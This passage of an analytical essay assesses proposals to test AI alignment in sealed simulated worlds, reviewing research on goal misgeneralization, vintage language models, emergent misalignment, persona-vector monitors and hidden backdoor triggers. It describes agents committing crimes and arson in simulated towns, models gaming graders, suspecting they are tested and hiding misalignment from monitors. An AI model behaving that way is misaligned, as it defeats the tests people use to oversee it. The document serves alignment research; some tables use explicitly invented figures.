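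Characters of this kind can distort a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment comparing language models playing shop customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The success rate of the AI agent serving them varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. If simulated villagers were also unusually polite, they would be less likely to provoke hostile behavior from an agent.

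### What varied simulations teach robots

Another commenter told Cannell that the same design might behave well in a sandbox but dangerously with access to the real world. Cannell replied that the operators need simulated scenarios varied enough to cover what the AI might meet. On this view, the exact physics matters much less than it does in a simulation of a nuclear weapon, because alignment is the same in any universe.

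Robotics engineers use a similar idea called domain randomization. They train a robot's controller in thousands of randomly varied simulated scenes, hoping that the real world will be like one more variation. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) evaluates controllers by varying the robot's starting state, the objects and their layout, the background, the surface, the lighting and the wording of instructions.

Varied training helps skills carry over to real robots, but engineers still have to test them there. Across nine robot-control models, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found only a weak positive correlation between performance in simulation and in reality. Simulation matched reality least well on tasks that require precise positioning or complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes. *SimVerity* (2026) measures whether designs that pass in simulation fail on physical hardware, so engineers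 can learn when to trust the simulator.

Such a measurement is possible because anyone can see whether the tube is in its hole. A disposition is harder to check, because an agent that cares about the villagers and one that wants pebbles may both water the fields. Asking the agent doesn't reliably reveal which it is. *Knowing But Not Doing*, a 2026 comparison of ten language models and 47 people, found that in both groups, the values they endorsed only weakly matched the ones they acted on.

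Domain randomization can even preserve a skill while teaching the wrong goal. It was the standard training method in the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose mice still ran skilfully to the wrong place. The researchers also proved why this can happen. Let the best possible score on any level be at most 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best average score, it may stop at the wrong goal whenever

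α ≤ ε.

If 1% of levels contain revealing situations, for example, training that tolerates an average loss of 0.01 may produce an agent that ignores the intended goal altogether. Varying the weather, houses and faces in the village does not change α. To change it, the operators have to vary what agents can get away with, and the runes are one way to do that. The operators must also score the revealing situations correctly, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume they can do.

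Variation that improves only skill poses a further risk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that a system with the wrong goal may do more harm if its abilities carry over well to new situations.

### Language models in game worlds

The company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns, each with ten language-model agents, for up to 15 days under the same rules and starting conditions. *Emergence World* (2026) reports that the agents produced very different societies depending on the model that ran them. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude town had no crime, while the Grok town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) recounts that Gemini's agents all survived despite conflict and destruction of property, while GPT-5-mini's all died with little violence. The towns had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes,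 but reports had no effect.

A fifth town mixed the models, and three of its agents survived. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports that Claude agents there began to use coercive tactics. Each town was run only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. But a model that commits no crimes among copies of itself may behave worse among other models, so the operators of a sealed test should vary which models an agent lives with as well as what it can do.

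These towns do not show whether a model would act the same way outside a game. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) comes closer to answering this. The researchers built three text games that differed only in their story. The player investigated a disease on an island, a fault in a company's computers or a theft in a mansion. Each game had the same four stages and let the player read, talk, test and move. The researchers gave three models ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "prefers conversation", and ran 1,890 sessions.

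How much agents read, talked and tested depended more on the story than on their personality, with the story explaining 5 to 31 times as much of the variation. Agents read more in the computer story, talked more in the disease story and ran more tests in the mansion. These differences were mostly not good strategy, since the habit the story encouraged tended to be associated with failure in two of the three games. A program trained to recognise the personalities in one story identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

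This is a problem for the runes, because an agent might face the same choice in a spell and in a computer program and still decide differently. Renaming the actions wouldn't solve it. When Wang and colleagues replaced words such as "read" and "talk" with meaningless codes, the story's influence did not weaken.

Some habits did carry over when the story changed, mainly when the personality description named concrete actions. One description that mentioned "conversation" and "discussion" had a fairly consistent effect across the games. When the researchers rewrote it in abstract terms with the same meaning, the consistency fell by 95%. So judges might have more reason to trust a specific habit, such as leaving other people's tallies alone, than a general impression of honesty. But a personality in a prompt is much shallower than a disposition acquired over a lifetime, and the games measured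 how agents gathered information, not whether they cheated.

Stories don't always matter this much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast abstract games as business decisions and repeated some of its experiments. In one, an undercover player became an analyst planted by a rival fund. The main findings about how models formed and updated their beliefs stayed the same.

A fairer trial of the runes would give the same agents both the pebble jar and an editable test file, match the rewards and the chances of being caught, and compare how often the agents cheated at each. Current models could take part, but they would not be sealed. In the simulated security exercises of Järviniemi and colleagues, most models considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated in more than half of their runs. A model that has read about Minecraft and AI testing would probably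 also consider whether a village with programmable runes was simulated.

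## Testing the design, and models raised without computers

Magic would make the village more like the world outside. Cannell's strongest reply to the critics is that this likeness matters less than they think, because nobody would take an AI out of the village and sit it down at a computer. The operators would use sealed worlds to find a good design, meaning an architecture and a method of training it. They would then train a new AI of that design from scratch in the real world. (Cannell once wrote that agents could "graduate" from simboxes and help with engineering, but a later comment changed "agents" to "architectures".)

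An AI trained this way would grow up with computers, so it would never discover that it had been raised in a false world, and would have no reason to resent anyone for that. But it would also know about AI testing, so its developers could not assume its good behaviour was sincere. Their reason for trusting it would have to be that other AIs of the same design had behaved well in a place where none of them suspected a test.

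### What carries over from one world to another

Cannell thinks the simulations don't have to match reality, because alignment is as general as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. On this view, critics who call the real world too different from the village are making a category mistake, like someone who accepts that the transformer works on Wikipedia but denies that it could work on news articles, music or the game of Go.

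The comparison works well for ability. A transformer can learn from almost any kind of data, and engineers who had tried it only on Wikipedia would have been right to expect that. But a transformer trained on Go records learns almost entirely different things from one trained on Wikipedia, even though they have the same architecture. An AI's values might be more like what a transformer learns than like its architecture.

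Another commenter pointed out that even a perfect design has to work the first time developers use it for an AI that could kill everyone. Cannell answered that, apart from deciding what the AI should be aligned with, developers would mostly just run the same code in the real world. But the same code might not produce the same AI, because training also depends on data and chance, which would differ.

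### Two thousand years of altruism

Cannell cites humans as evidence that alignment does not depend on technology. The human genome has hardly changed in 2,000 years, and love, altruism and empathy work about as well now as they did then. Cannell calls this a lower bound that a designed AI could improve on.

Human history is a far larger experiment of this kind than any in AI research. Evolution shaped the human brain in a world without writing or computers. Millions of people have since learned to program, and there is no sign that it makes them worse parents or neighbours. If someone had observed our early ancestors and predicted that their descendants would still care for one another after inventing software, they would have been right.

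They would have had more trouble predicting whom those descendants would care about. Many Romans who loved their children also owned slaves and enjoyed watching prisoners die in the arena. People with nearly the same genome now condemn slavery and killing for entertainment. The capacity for sympathy may come from the design, but who receives that sympathy seems to depend a lot on upbringing and institutions. This is a problem for a design test, because an AI could have a sound capacity for sympathy and still learn, from different data, not to extend it to humans.

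People who learn to program also change much less than an AI might. They keep the same body and the same need for other people, and nobody retrains their brains on millions of scored examples. They can't copy themselves, and they live among others who together are far stronger than they are. Absolute rulers have been the least constrained by the strength of others, and many treated their subjects terribly. The human record is therefore good evidence that a new skill need not destroy altruism, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that also gains the ability to copy and edit itself.

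### The same design with different data

Defending the cost of simboxes, Cannell wrote that an AI's design is exactly the same inside and outside a simbox, and that only the data it receives, and therefore what it knows, differs. A commenter replied that data might be a large part of what makes alignment succeed. If an agent learns what to value from experience, two agents with the same design could learn to value different things.

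Language models provide some evidence for this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI. They found that discussion of AI in the training data contributes to misalignment. They call this self-fulfilling, since a model trained on text that mostly portrays AIs as treacherous may learn that AIs behave that way.

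Discussion of AI is one known cause of misalignment, and agents raised in a village without computers never encounter it. An AI trained from scratch on the internet would read decades of stories and essays about machines that turn on their makers, including the arguments over simboxes. Its developers could filter out that text or add text about well-behaved AIs, but they could not learn from the sealed test how sensitive their design was to such text.

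The same commenter suggested building one master simulation and raising agents of many designs on the same data, so that any differences between the agents would come from their designs. Operators could also raise one design in several very different worlds. A design that produced kind agents among monks, merchants and bandits would at least be robust to those differences in upbringing, though exposure to text about AI might still change how its agents behaved.

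### One design, many outcomes

The same design and the same data don't always produce the same AI. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs that tested whether they understood that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

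All of those models started from one copy of BERT, so they had more in common than two AIs trained separately from scratch would. The test measured grammar, not values, but dispositions can also vary with the seed, as they did in Golechha and colleagues' smaller Olmo model.

Seeds can also change how a model responds to later training. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) trained language models to continue lists of random numbers, and calculated which numbers pushed a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. Training a fresh copy on the same lists, but without training it to predict certain chosen numbers, changed its favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of one training recipe with different seeds or a different order of data. These results are preliminary and concern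 a trivial preference, but they suggest that developers could not assume that training they found harmless for one AI would be harmless for the next AI of the same design.

A design test should therefore estimate how often the design produces a bad AI. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a bad AI to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1%.

Cannell's estimate of the cost leaves this out. He estimates that a run would cost less than $10 million, for a model the size of a brain with the equivalent of 30 years of experience. Developers would need some number N of runs to perfect a design anyway, so if they did these in sealed worlds and then trained the finished design once outside, they would pay for N + 1 runs instead of N. But most of those N runs would test versions the developers discarded, and only runs of the finished design show how reliable it is. At $10 million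 each, 300 runs of the finished design would cost $3 billion. Raising a thousand agents at once in a single run wouldn't help, since Cannell expects them to share one model.

Copying makes this variation more dangerous in AIs than in people. Psychologists commonly estimate that about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath. A population of a million adults would then include about 10,000 psychopaths and 990,000 people who can restrain them. Suppose an AI design also goes wrong in 1% of training runs, and a company trains one AI and makes a million copies. There is a 99% chance that none of the copies is bad and a 1% chance that all of them are, with no good ones to restrain them.

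### A library from before computers

The commenter who worried about data also doubted that operators could produce enough of it. An AI in a sealed world can't read the internet, so someone would have to create other text for it, perhaps by simulating a whole civilisation. But people wrote an enormous amount before anyone built an electronic computer, and researchers have begun to train language models on some of it. They call these vintage language models.

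One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The team also trained a twin on modern web text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, so researchers can make controlled comparisons.

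Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 cut the gap by about half. The two models perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

The twins are also relevant to the dispute about data. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend people. A transformer trained on the books of 1930 seems to pick up the opinions of 1930 as readily as the grammar. Cannell could reply that opinions are different from altruism, and that an agent designed to care about others would do so whatever it had read. Talkie was not designed that way, so testing it could not refute this claim.

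The text talkie was trained on is also more modern than a medieval village. Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the 1830s, Lovelace published notes on how to program it in 1843, and Čapek's play about robots that exterminate humanity appeared in English in 1923. A large library of older text could include any of these. A pre-1931 model can therefore have learned the idea of a programmable machine, and even of a machine uprising, without training on any modern code.

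### How the present leaks in

The team had difficulty keeping later facts out of talkie. When someone asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several laws he signed. Its answers also included some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but old books often have new introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Text from the late 1940s could mention the first electronic computers as easily as the United Nations.

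Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with a smaller model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' details from its 54 billion tokens of text. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still wrote "Digitized by Google". A villager who found that phrase in an old manuscript might start asking about things the test is meant to hide. Luo and colleagues concede that it is hard to remove every such trace.

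Training a model to hold a conversation can also let modern influences leak in. The talkie team used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks to teach it how to answer requests. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

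Models could pass on more than style this way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model inherits its teacher's misalignment through data that look harmless. This is probably a small risk for talkie, since Long and Paulo found that the most effective hidden signals differ from model to model. Still, anyone measuring talkie's dispositions should know that Claude helped shape them.

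Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking TypewriterLM's answers from old documents, though a modern AI could help write the questions. They accepted an answer only if every word in it came from the source passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". The operators of a sealed world could do the same to teach their agents manners without teaching them about the present.

None of these models would make a capable villager in the sealed world. On a set of easy school science questions, talkie scores 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scores 77.4%. Talkie also seems unable to identify when its knowledge ends. In Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, David Duvenaud, who helped create talkie, says that such models are not yet smart enough to work that out by introspection. This limitation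 is useful for an experiment, because a model that can't tell what year its knowledge ends is unlikely to be hiding bad intentions from its testers.

### First lessons in Python

Levine and colleagues gave several vintage models of different sizes, and their modern twins, a standard set of Python programming exercises. The models saw a few example programs in the prompt and then had to write a new one. Their weights did not change, so they had to learn from the prompt, as an AI would learn to program from a manual.

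Each model had 100 attempts at every exercise, and one correct answer counted as solving it. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. The vintage models still did far worse than their twins, although they slowly improved with size. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example.

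In the best-known success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example and tries small changes could also find the right change within 100 attempts.

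A developer called ricdomolm then taught talkie to program by changing its weights. *talkie-1930-coder* describes fine-tuning the basic version of talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software, and *talkie-web-coder* describes the same training for the twin. Both models then tried each of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified several times.

| Model | Tasks solved in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
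| Talkie, raised on pre-1931 text | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Twin, raised on web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The twin's lead is fewer than six tasks, and about half of it comes from one good run. Talkie solved as many tasks in its two best runs as the twin did in its other two. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Each row also comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so another round of training might have reversed the order.

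Both models are poor programmers, so it is hard to say how much talkie's original training data held it back. At this level, though, 100,000 examples seem to have nearly made up for the lack of modern code in that data. An AI that leaves a world without computers could stop being a beginner at programming quite soon if its developers train it, which would give them little time to observe how it behaves while it is still one.

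### How long ignorance lasts

Developers might try to keep their real-world AI ignorant of programming, at least for a while, by filtering its training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this kind of ignorance lasts, using knowledge of biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make such weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on related text.

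The filtered models strongly resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

But the filtered models could use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt or a search tool could find it. Talkie showed a weak form of the same ability in its Python exercises, where it wrote programs with the help of examples it had never seen in training. Filtering can therefore keep an AI from learning to program during training, but a capable enough AI may still be able to program if it can read a manual.

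### An experiment nobody has published

All of these results concern ability. ricdomolm's pages report no test of whether either model became more dishonest, more harmful or less cooperative after learning to repair software. No published study seems to have measured alignment in a vintage model before and after it learned to program, though the twins make such an experiment possible.

Researchers would first give talkie and its twin the same training in conversation, without help from a modern AI. Then they would teach some copies of each model to program, and teach other copies a skill that takes as much training but is unrelated to computers. Without the second group, they couldn't tell whether a change came from learning to program or from the extra training alone. The unrelated skill could be an invented language with a strict grammar, because neither model would already know it and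 a program could mark the exercises.

The code in the course should be correct and written for people who asked for it, because examples with hidden flaws can cause emergent misalignment by themselves. The repair records from ricdomolm are not ideal because they contain text written by modern AI agents as well as code.

The tests before and after the course would have to make sense to a reader from 1930. Instead of asking about shutting down an AI, the researchers could ask what a steward should do with the keys to an employer's cash box. They should score dated opinions separately from willingness to cheat or harm someone, so that talkie's views on empire don't count as a change of character. After the course they should also repeat some questions inside a Python template, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only with such a cue.

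The table gives five possible results, with invented figures for the rise in misaligned answers, in percentage points.

| Talkie, programming | Talkie, language | Twin, programming | Twin, language | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Learning to program is harmless after either upbringing |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Any large course can spoil an earlier test result |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Programming is harmful after either upbringing |
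| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | An AI raised without computers is unprepared for them |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Something in modern text makes programming harmful |

The result in the top row would support the proponents, and those in the next two rows would support the critics. The last two results would favour some proponents over others. If only talkie got worse, that would undermine AlexFromSafeTransition's plan to release an AI from the sealed world, but not Cannell's plan, because Cannell's final AI grows up with computers. If only the twin got worse, the released AI would be the safer one. Cannell's operators would have approved a design after testing agents that had never read the harmful text, and then trained the final AI on that text.

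How many runs this would take depends on how much the seeds matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two courses, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

16σ²/δ²

runs of each course, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Golechha and colleagues' first two runs averaged 12.8% and 10.0% on their tests, which gives a σ of about 2 points. Detecting a 2-point effect in talkie would then take 16 runs of each course, and detecting a 2-point difference between talkie's effect and the twin's would take 32 runs of all four, or 128 in total. An effect as large as 6 points would need only a few. Two runs of another model are a shaky basis for these figures, and no amount of fine-tuning would change the fact that there is only one talkie and one twin.

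A result of zero everywhere would also be hard to interpret. Betley and colleagues found that weak models hardly changed after training on insecure code, so the researchers should put extra copies of both models through that training. If the twin became misaligned and talkie didn't, this would support the suggestion that a model has to recognise the flaws as malicious before they affect its character. If neither changed, the models would probably be too weak for the main experiment to mean much. Better subjects may be on the way, since Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT.

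Testing Cannell's claim about designs would take a different comparison. Researchers could train AIs of five designs on old text and test their alignment without any code. They would then train the same five designs on modern text, including programming, and test them again. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the chance that both tests would rank the five designs in the same order would be only 1 in 120. Cannell's claim could hold even if every design did worse after modern training, provided that the best design on the first test was still the best on the second and was good enough to trust.

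## Evidence gathered while programming is being added

Developers can teach an AI programming a little at a time and test it after each step. This would let them watch the AI at stages that a sealed test cannot reach, such as when it writes its first ten lines of code or first becomes able to edit the records of its own work.

### Teaching in steps

A stepwise course could run as follows.

1. The developers fix a set of tests and save a copy of the AI.
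2. They write down the result they expect on each test after the next lesson, and how far it may differ.
3. They teach one short programming lesson. Another copy gets an equally long lesson unrelated to computers, as in the proposed experiment with talkie and its twin.
4. They repeat the tests on copies that they then discard, once in plain words and once with code in the prompt.
5. If a result falls outside the expected range, they stop, go back to the saved copy and look for the cause.

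Dubiński and colleagues found that code in the prompt can bring out misalignment that plain questions miss, so the tests need to include it. Writing the predictions down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. A surprising improvement should stop the course too, because it may only mean that the AI has got better at pleasing its grader, as happened with o3.

The predictions need some basis. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer one for habits that a model picks up from bad examples. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate in the subject taught and q the rate in another subject, then approximately

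Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For each pair of subjects, much the same α and β fitted models of different makes and sizes. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, for example, a model that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time in the subject taught would give them about 4% of the time in the other, and a rate of 50% would go with one of about 16%.

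Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. One model, OLMo 3, did not fit the pattern on some subjects, so a failed prediction might only mean that the AI is unusual. The experiments used advice, not code, so developers would first have to measure α and β for programming lessons on other models.

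### A gradual rise and a sudden one

Suppose the developers ask an AI 1,000 questions before the course and again after each of five lessons. The AI gives two misaligned answers before the course, and the developers predict no more than six after any lesson. If its true rate of misaligned answers stayed at 0.2%, chance alone would produce more than six in about one of every 200 tests. The table shows invented results for two AIs.

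| Time of test | Misaligned answers, first AI | Misaligned answers, second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 2 | 2 |
| After lesson 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After lesson 2 | 5 | 2 |
| After lesson 3 | 9, so the course stops | 3 |
| After lesson 4 | – | 2 |
| After lesson 5 | – | 2 |
| After a month at work | – | 210 |

The developers catch the first AI while it still behaves well more than 99% of the time. The second passes every test but keeps learning at work, and its behaviour changes suddenly after the last test. If the change had come during lesson 4, the next test would have caught it, and the developers could have gone back to the copy from lesson 3. Shorter lessons would narrow down when a change happened, but would not help if it came after the course.

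Small changes also take many questions to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Rewording the same few questions is not enough, because a model tends to answer all the versions alike.

Real models show both patterns. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and tested the open ones repeatedly during training. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the 12, had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 but was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in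 misalignment, stopping early enough to avoid it would have kept at least 90% of the skill.

This result is more hopeful than that of Betley and colleagues, whose experiment found that skill and misalignment kept rising together. But when Schreiber and Goldstein taught models reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared on average about 39% of the way through training, and no model could acquire 90% of the skill without it. They suggest that skill and misalignment are harder to separate when what is taught is itself close to the harm. Stopping training early may also leave some misalignment in place, since one model stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version under prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour.

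Kaplan found a case in which the change was gradual or sudden depending on the test. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers each, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked whether they would turn down chances to gain more resources or access than a task needed. The table shows how much less often they gave the aligned answer than a copy trained only on correct advice. The last column shows the shift in a measure of power-seeking taken from the model's internal activity, as a percentage of the shift when all the answers were harmful.

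| Harmful share | Drop with reasoning on, in points | Drop with reasoning off, in points | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until nine in ten answers were harmful. When 75% were harmful, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. The model was not scheming in its reasoning, which was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests, among other explanations, that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Developers should therefore repeat each test with reasoning off, if the AI has that setting, and also examine the AI's internals.

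### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it became misaligned (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm.

From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They amplified each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and suppressed the most promising ones in the misaligned models. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they call it the toxic persona. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned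 models. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen one of them.

The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment tests found no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice and 75% for code, so the feature gave a warning at a lower share of bad data. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat at programming, which scored 0% on the same tests but had become more deceptive by other measures.

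Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o by training the model on secure code, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that was one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, also after 35 steps, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour had not quite returned to its original level after 180 steps. Retraining can also leave misalignment that reappears only in response to a cue, so going back to an earlier saved copy of the model would be safer than retraining a misaligned one.

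Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was brief. A long programming course would change much of what the AI knows, so features found before the course may be a poor guide to the model afterwards.

An AI from the village would have met liars and bullies, so it might have a similar feature before its first programming lesson. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a way to extract the relevant part of a model's activity before any misaligned version exists. Developers could then choose both their measure and their tests in advance.

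### Persona vectors

A simpler tool is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Developers first describe a trait in ordinary words, such as "evil". They then record the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other (explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The difference is a direction in the model's activity, and developers can track how far training moves the model along it.

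The vector can also help developers predict a change before training. They run the examples from a planned lesson through the model and compare the lesson's answers with the model's own answers to the same requests. If the lesson's answers lie much further in the "evil" direction, training on them will probably push the model that way, and the developers can remove the worst ones.

This would be least useful for an AI's first programming lesson, because a security flaw it could not yet recognise might not show up in its internal activity. Developers would have to check the later lessons again as the AI's understanding improved. The vectors may remain usable as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed them through the original training of OLMo 3 and found that they form early and still work on later versions of the model.

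Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven such directions, including honesty and power-seeking, and took readings from four models every ten steps of training. Their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor using only a vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions and raised a false alarm on 25.5% of the safe ones.

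The monitor was accurate but seldom gave early warning. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavioural tests did, 16 at the same point and four later. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to run the full tests, since it needs fewer resources than they do. Nghiem and colleagues also had to calibrate it on examples of dangerous training, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for a sudden internal change that would reliably predict misalignment but found none that could be reproduced.

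Internal readings can also raise false alarms because harmless training can shift them. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice alone did not make the model behave worse, yet it moved the power-seeking measure about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards. A programming course would probably move such measures too, even if all its examples were good, which is another reason to train a comparison copy.

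### Misbehaviour that nothing has triggered yet

Ideally, developers would detect a conditional failure from an AI's internal activity while the AI was still behaving well. A small independent project tried this in 2026. The plan was to train Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, then on 10,000 good conversations, and then look for hidden misalignment with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

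The experiment's medical cues failed to bring out the hidden misalignment, but a control model trained only on the good conversations became slightly misaligned. It gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time when the prompt included a sentence identifying it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and 2.1% of the time without that sentence. The original model gave none in either case. The software had inserted the sentence into all 10,000 training examples without the experimenter noticing. Two more training runs gave similar results.

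When the sentence was absent, the tool's descriptions of the control model did not differ measurably from those of the original. This is only weak evidence that the misalignment was undetectable, because the descriptions looked no more harmful when the sentence was present. The experimenter had chosen answers at random, and hardly any were misaligned. In a second comparison, good and bad answers given with the sentence present could be told apart fairly well within eight tokens. By then the model had already started on a bad answer, so this does not settle whether the misalignment could be detected when the sentence was absent.

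For a stepwise course, the accident with the sentence may matter more than the tool's failure. If all the lessons share a feature, such as a greeting or a file name, the AI's behavior could come to depend on it, and a test that always includes that feature would never show how the AI behaves without it. Developers should vary these details in both the lessons and the tests.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success finding behaviors that they or others had deliberately planted. They trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two models still differed. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The method was not given this information, but it ranked prompts close to the trigger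 well above unrelated ones, scoring 0.78 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.18. However, the pool of prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen because they were close to the triggers.

This method would be harder to use on an AI that has just learned to program. The obvious clean model to compare it with is the copy saved before the programming course, but that copy would differ from the AI on every prompt about code simply because it couldn't program. A copy trained on carefully checked code might be a better reference.

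If developers already suspect one part of the course, they can narrow the search. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on bad advice with an instruction to be evil. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 48.1% of the time with the instruction and 1.2% of the time without it. Other prompts also brought the behaviour back, to varying degrees. The best predictor of how often a prompt did so was how closely its effect on the model's internal activity resembled that of the training examples. This similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. Developers could use this measure to choose which prompts to test first.

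According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), much of the success in finding hidden misalignment comes from models in internal conflict, and the same methods can miss a model that is sincerely misaligned. An AI from the village might well be sincerely misaligned. If it wants a high tally and has never had to conceal this, it may show no sign of lying.

### Predictions checked against real use

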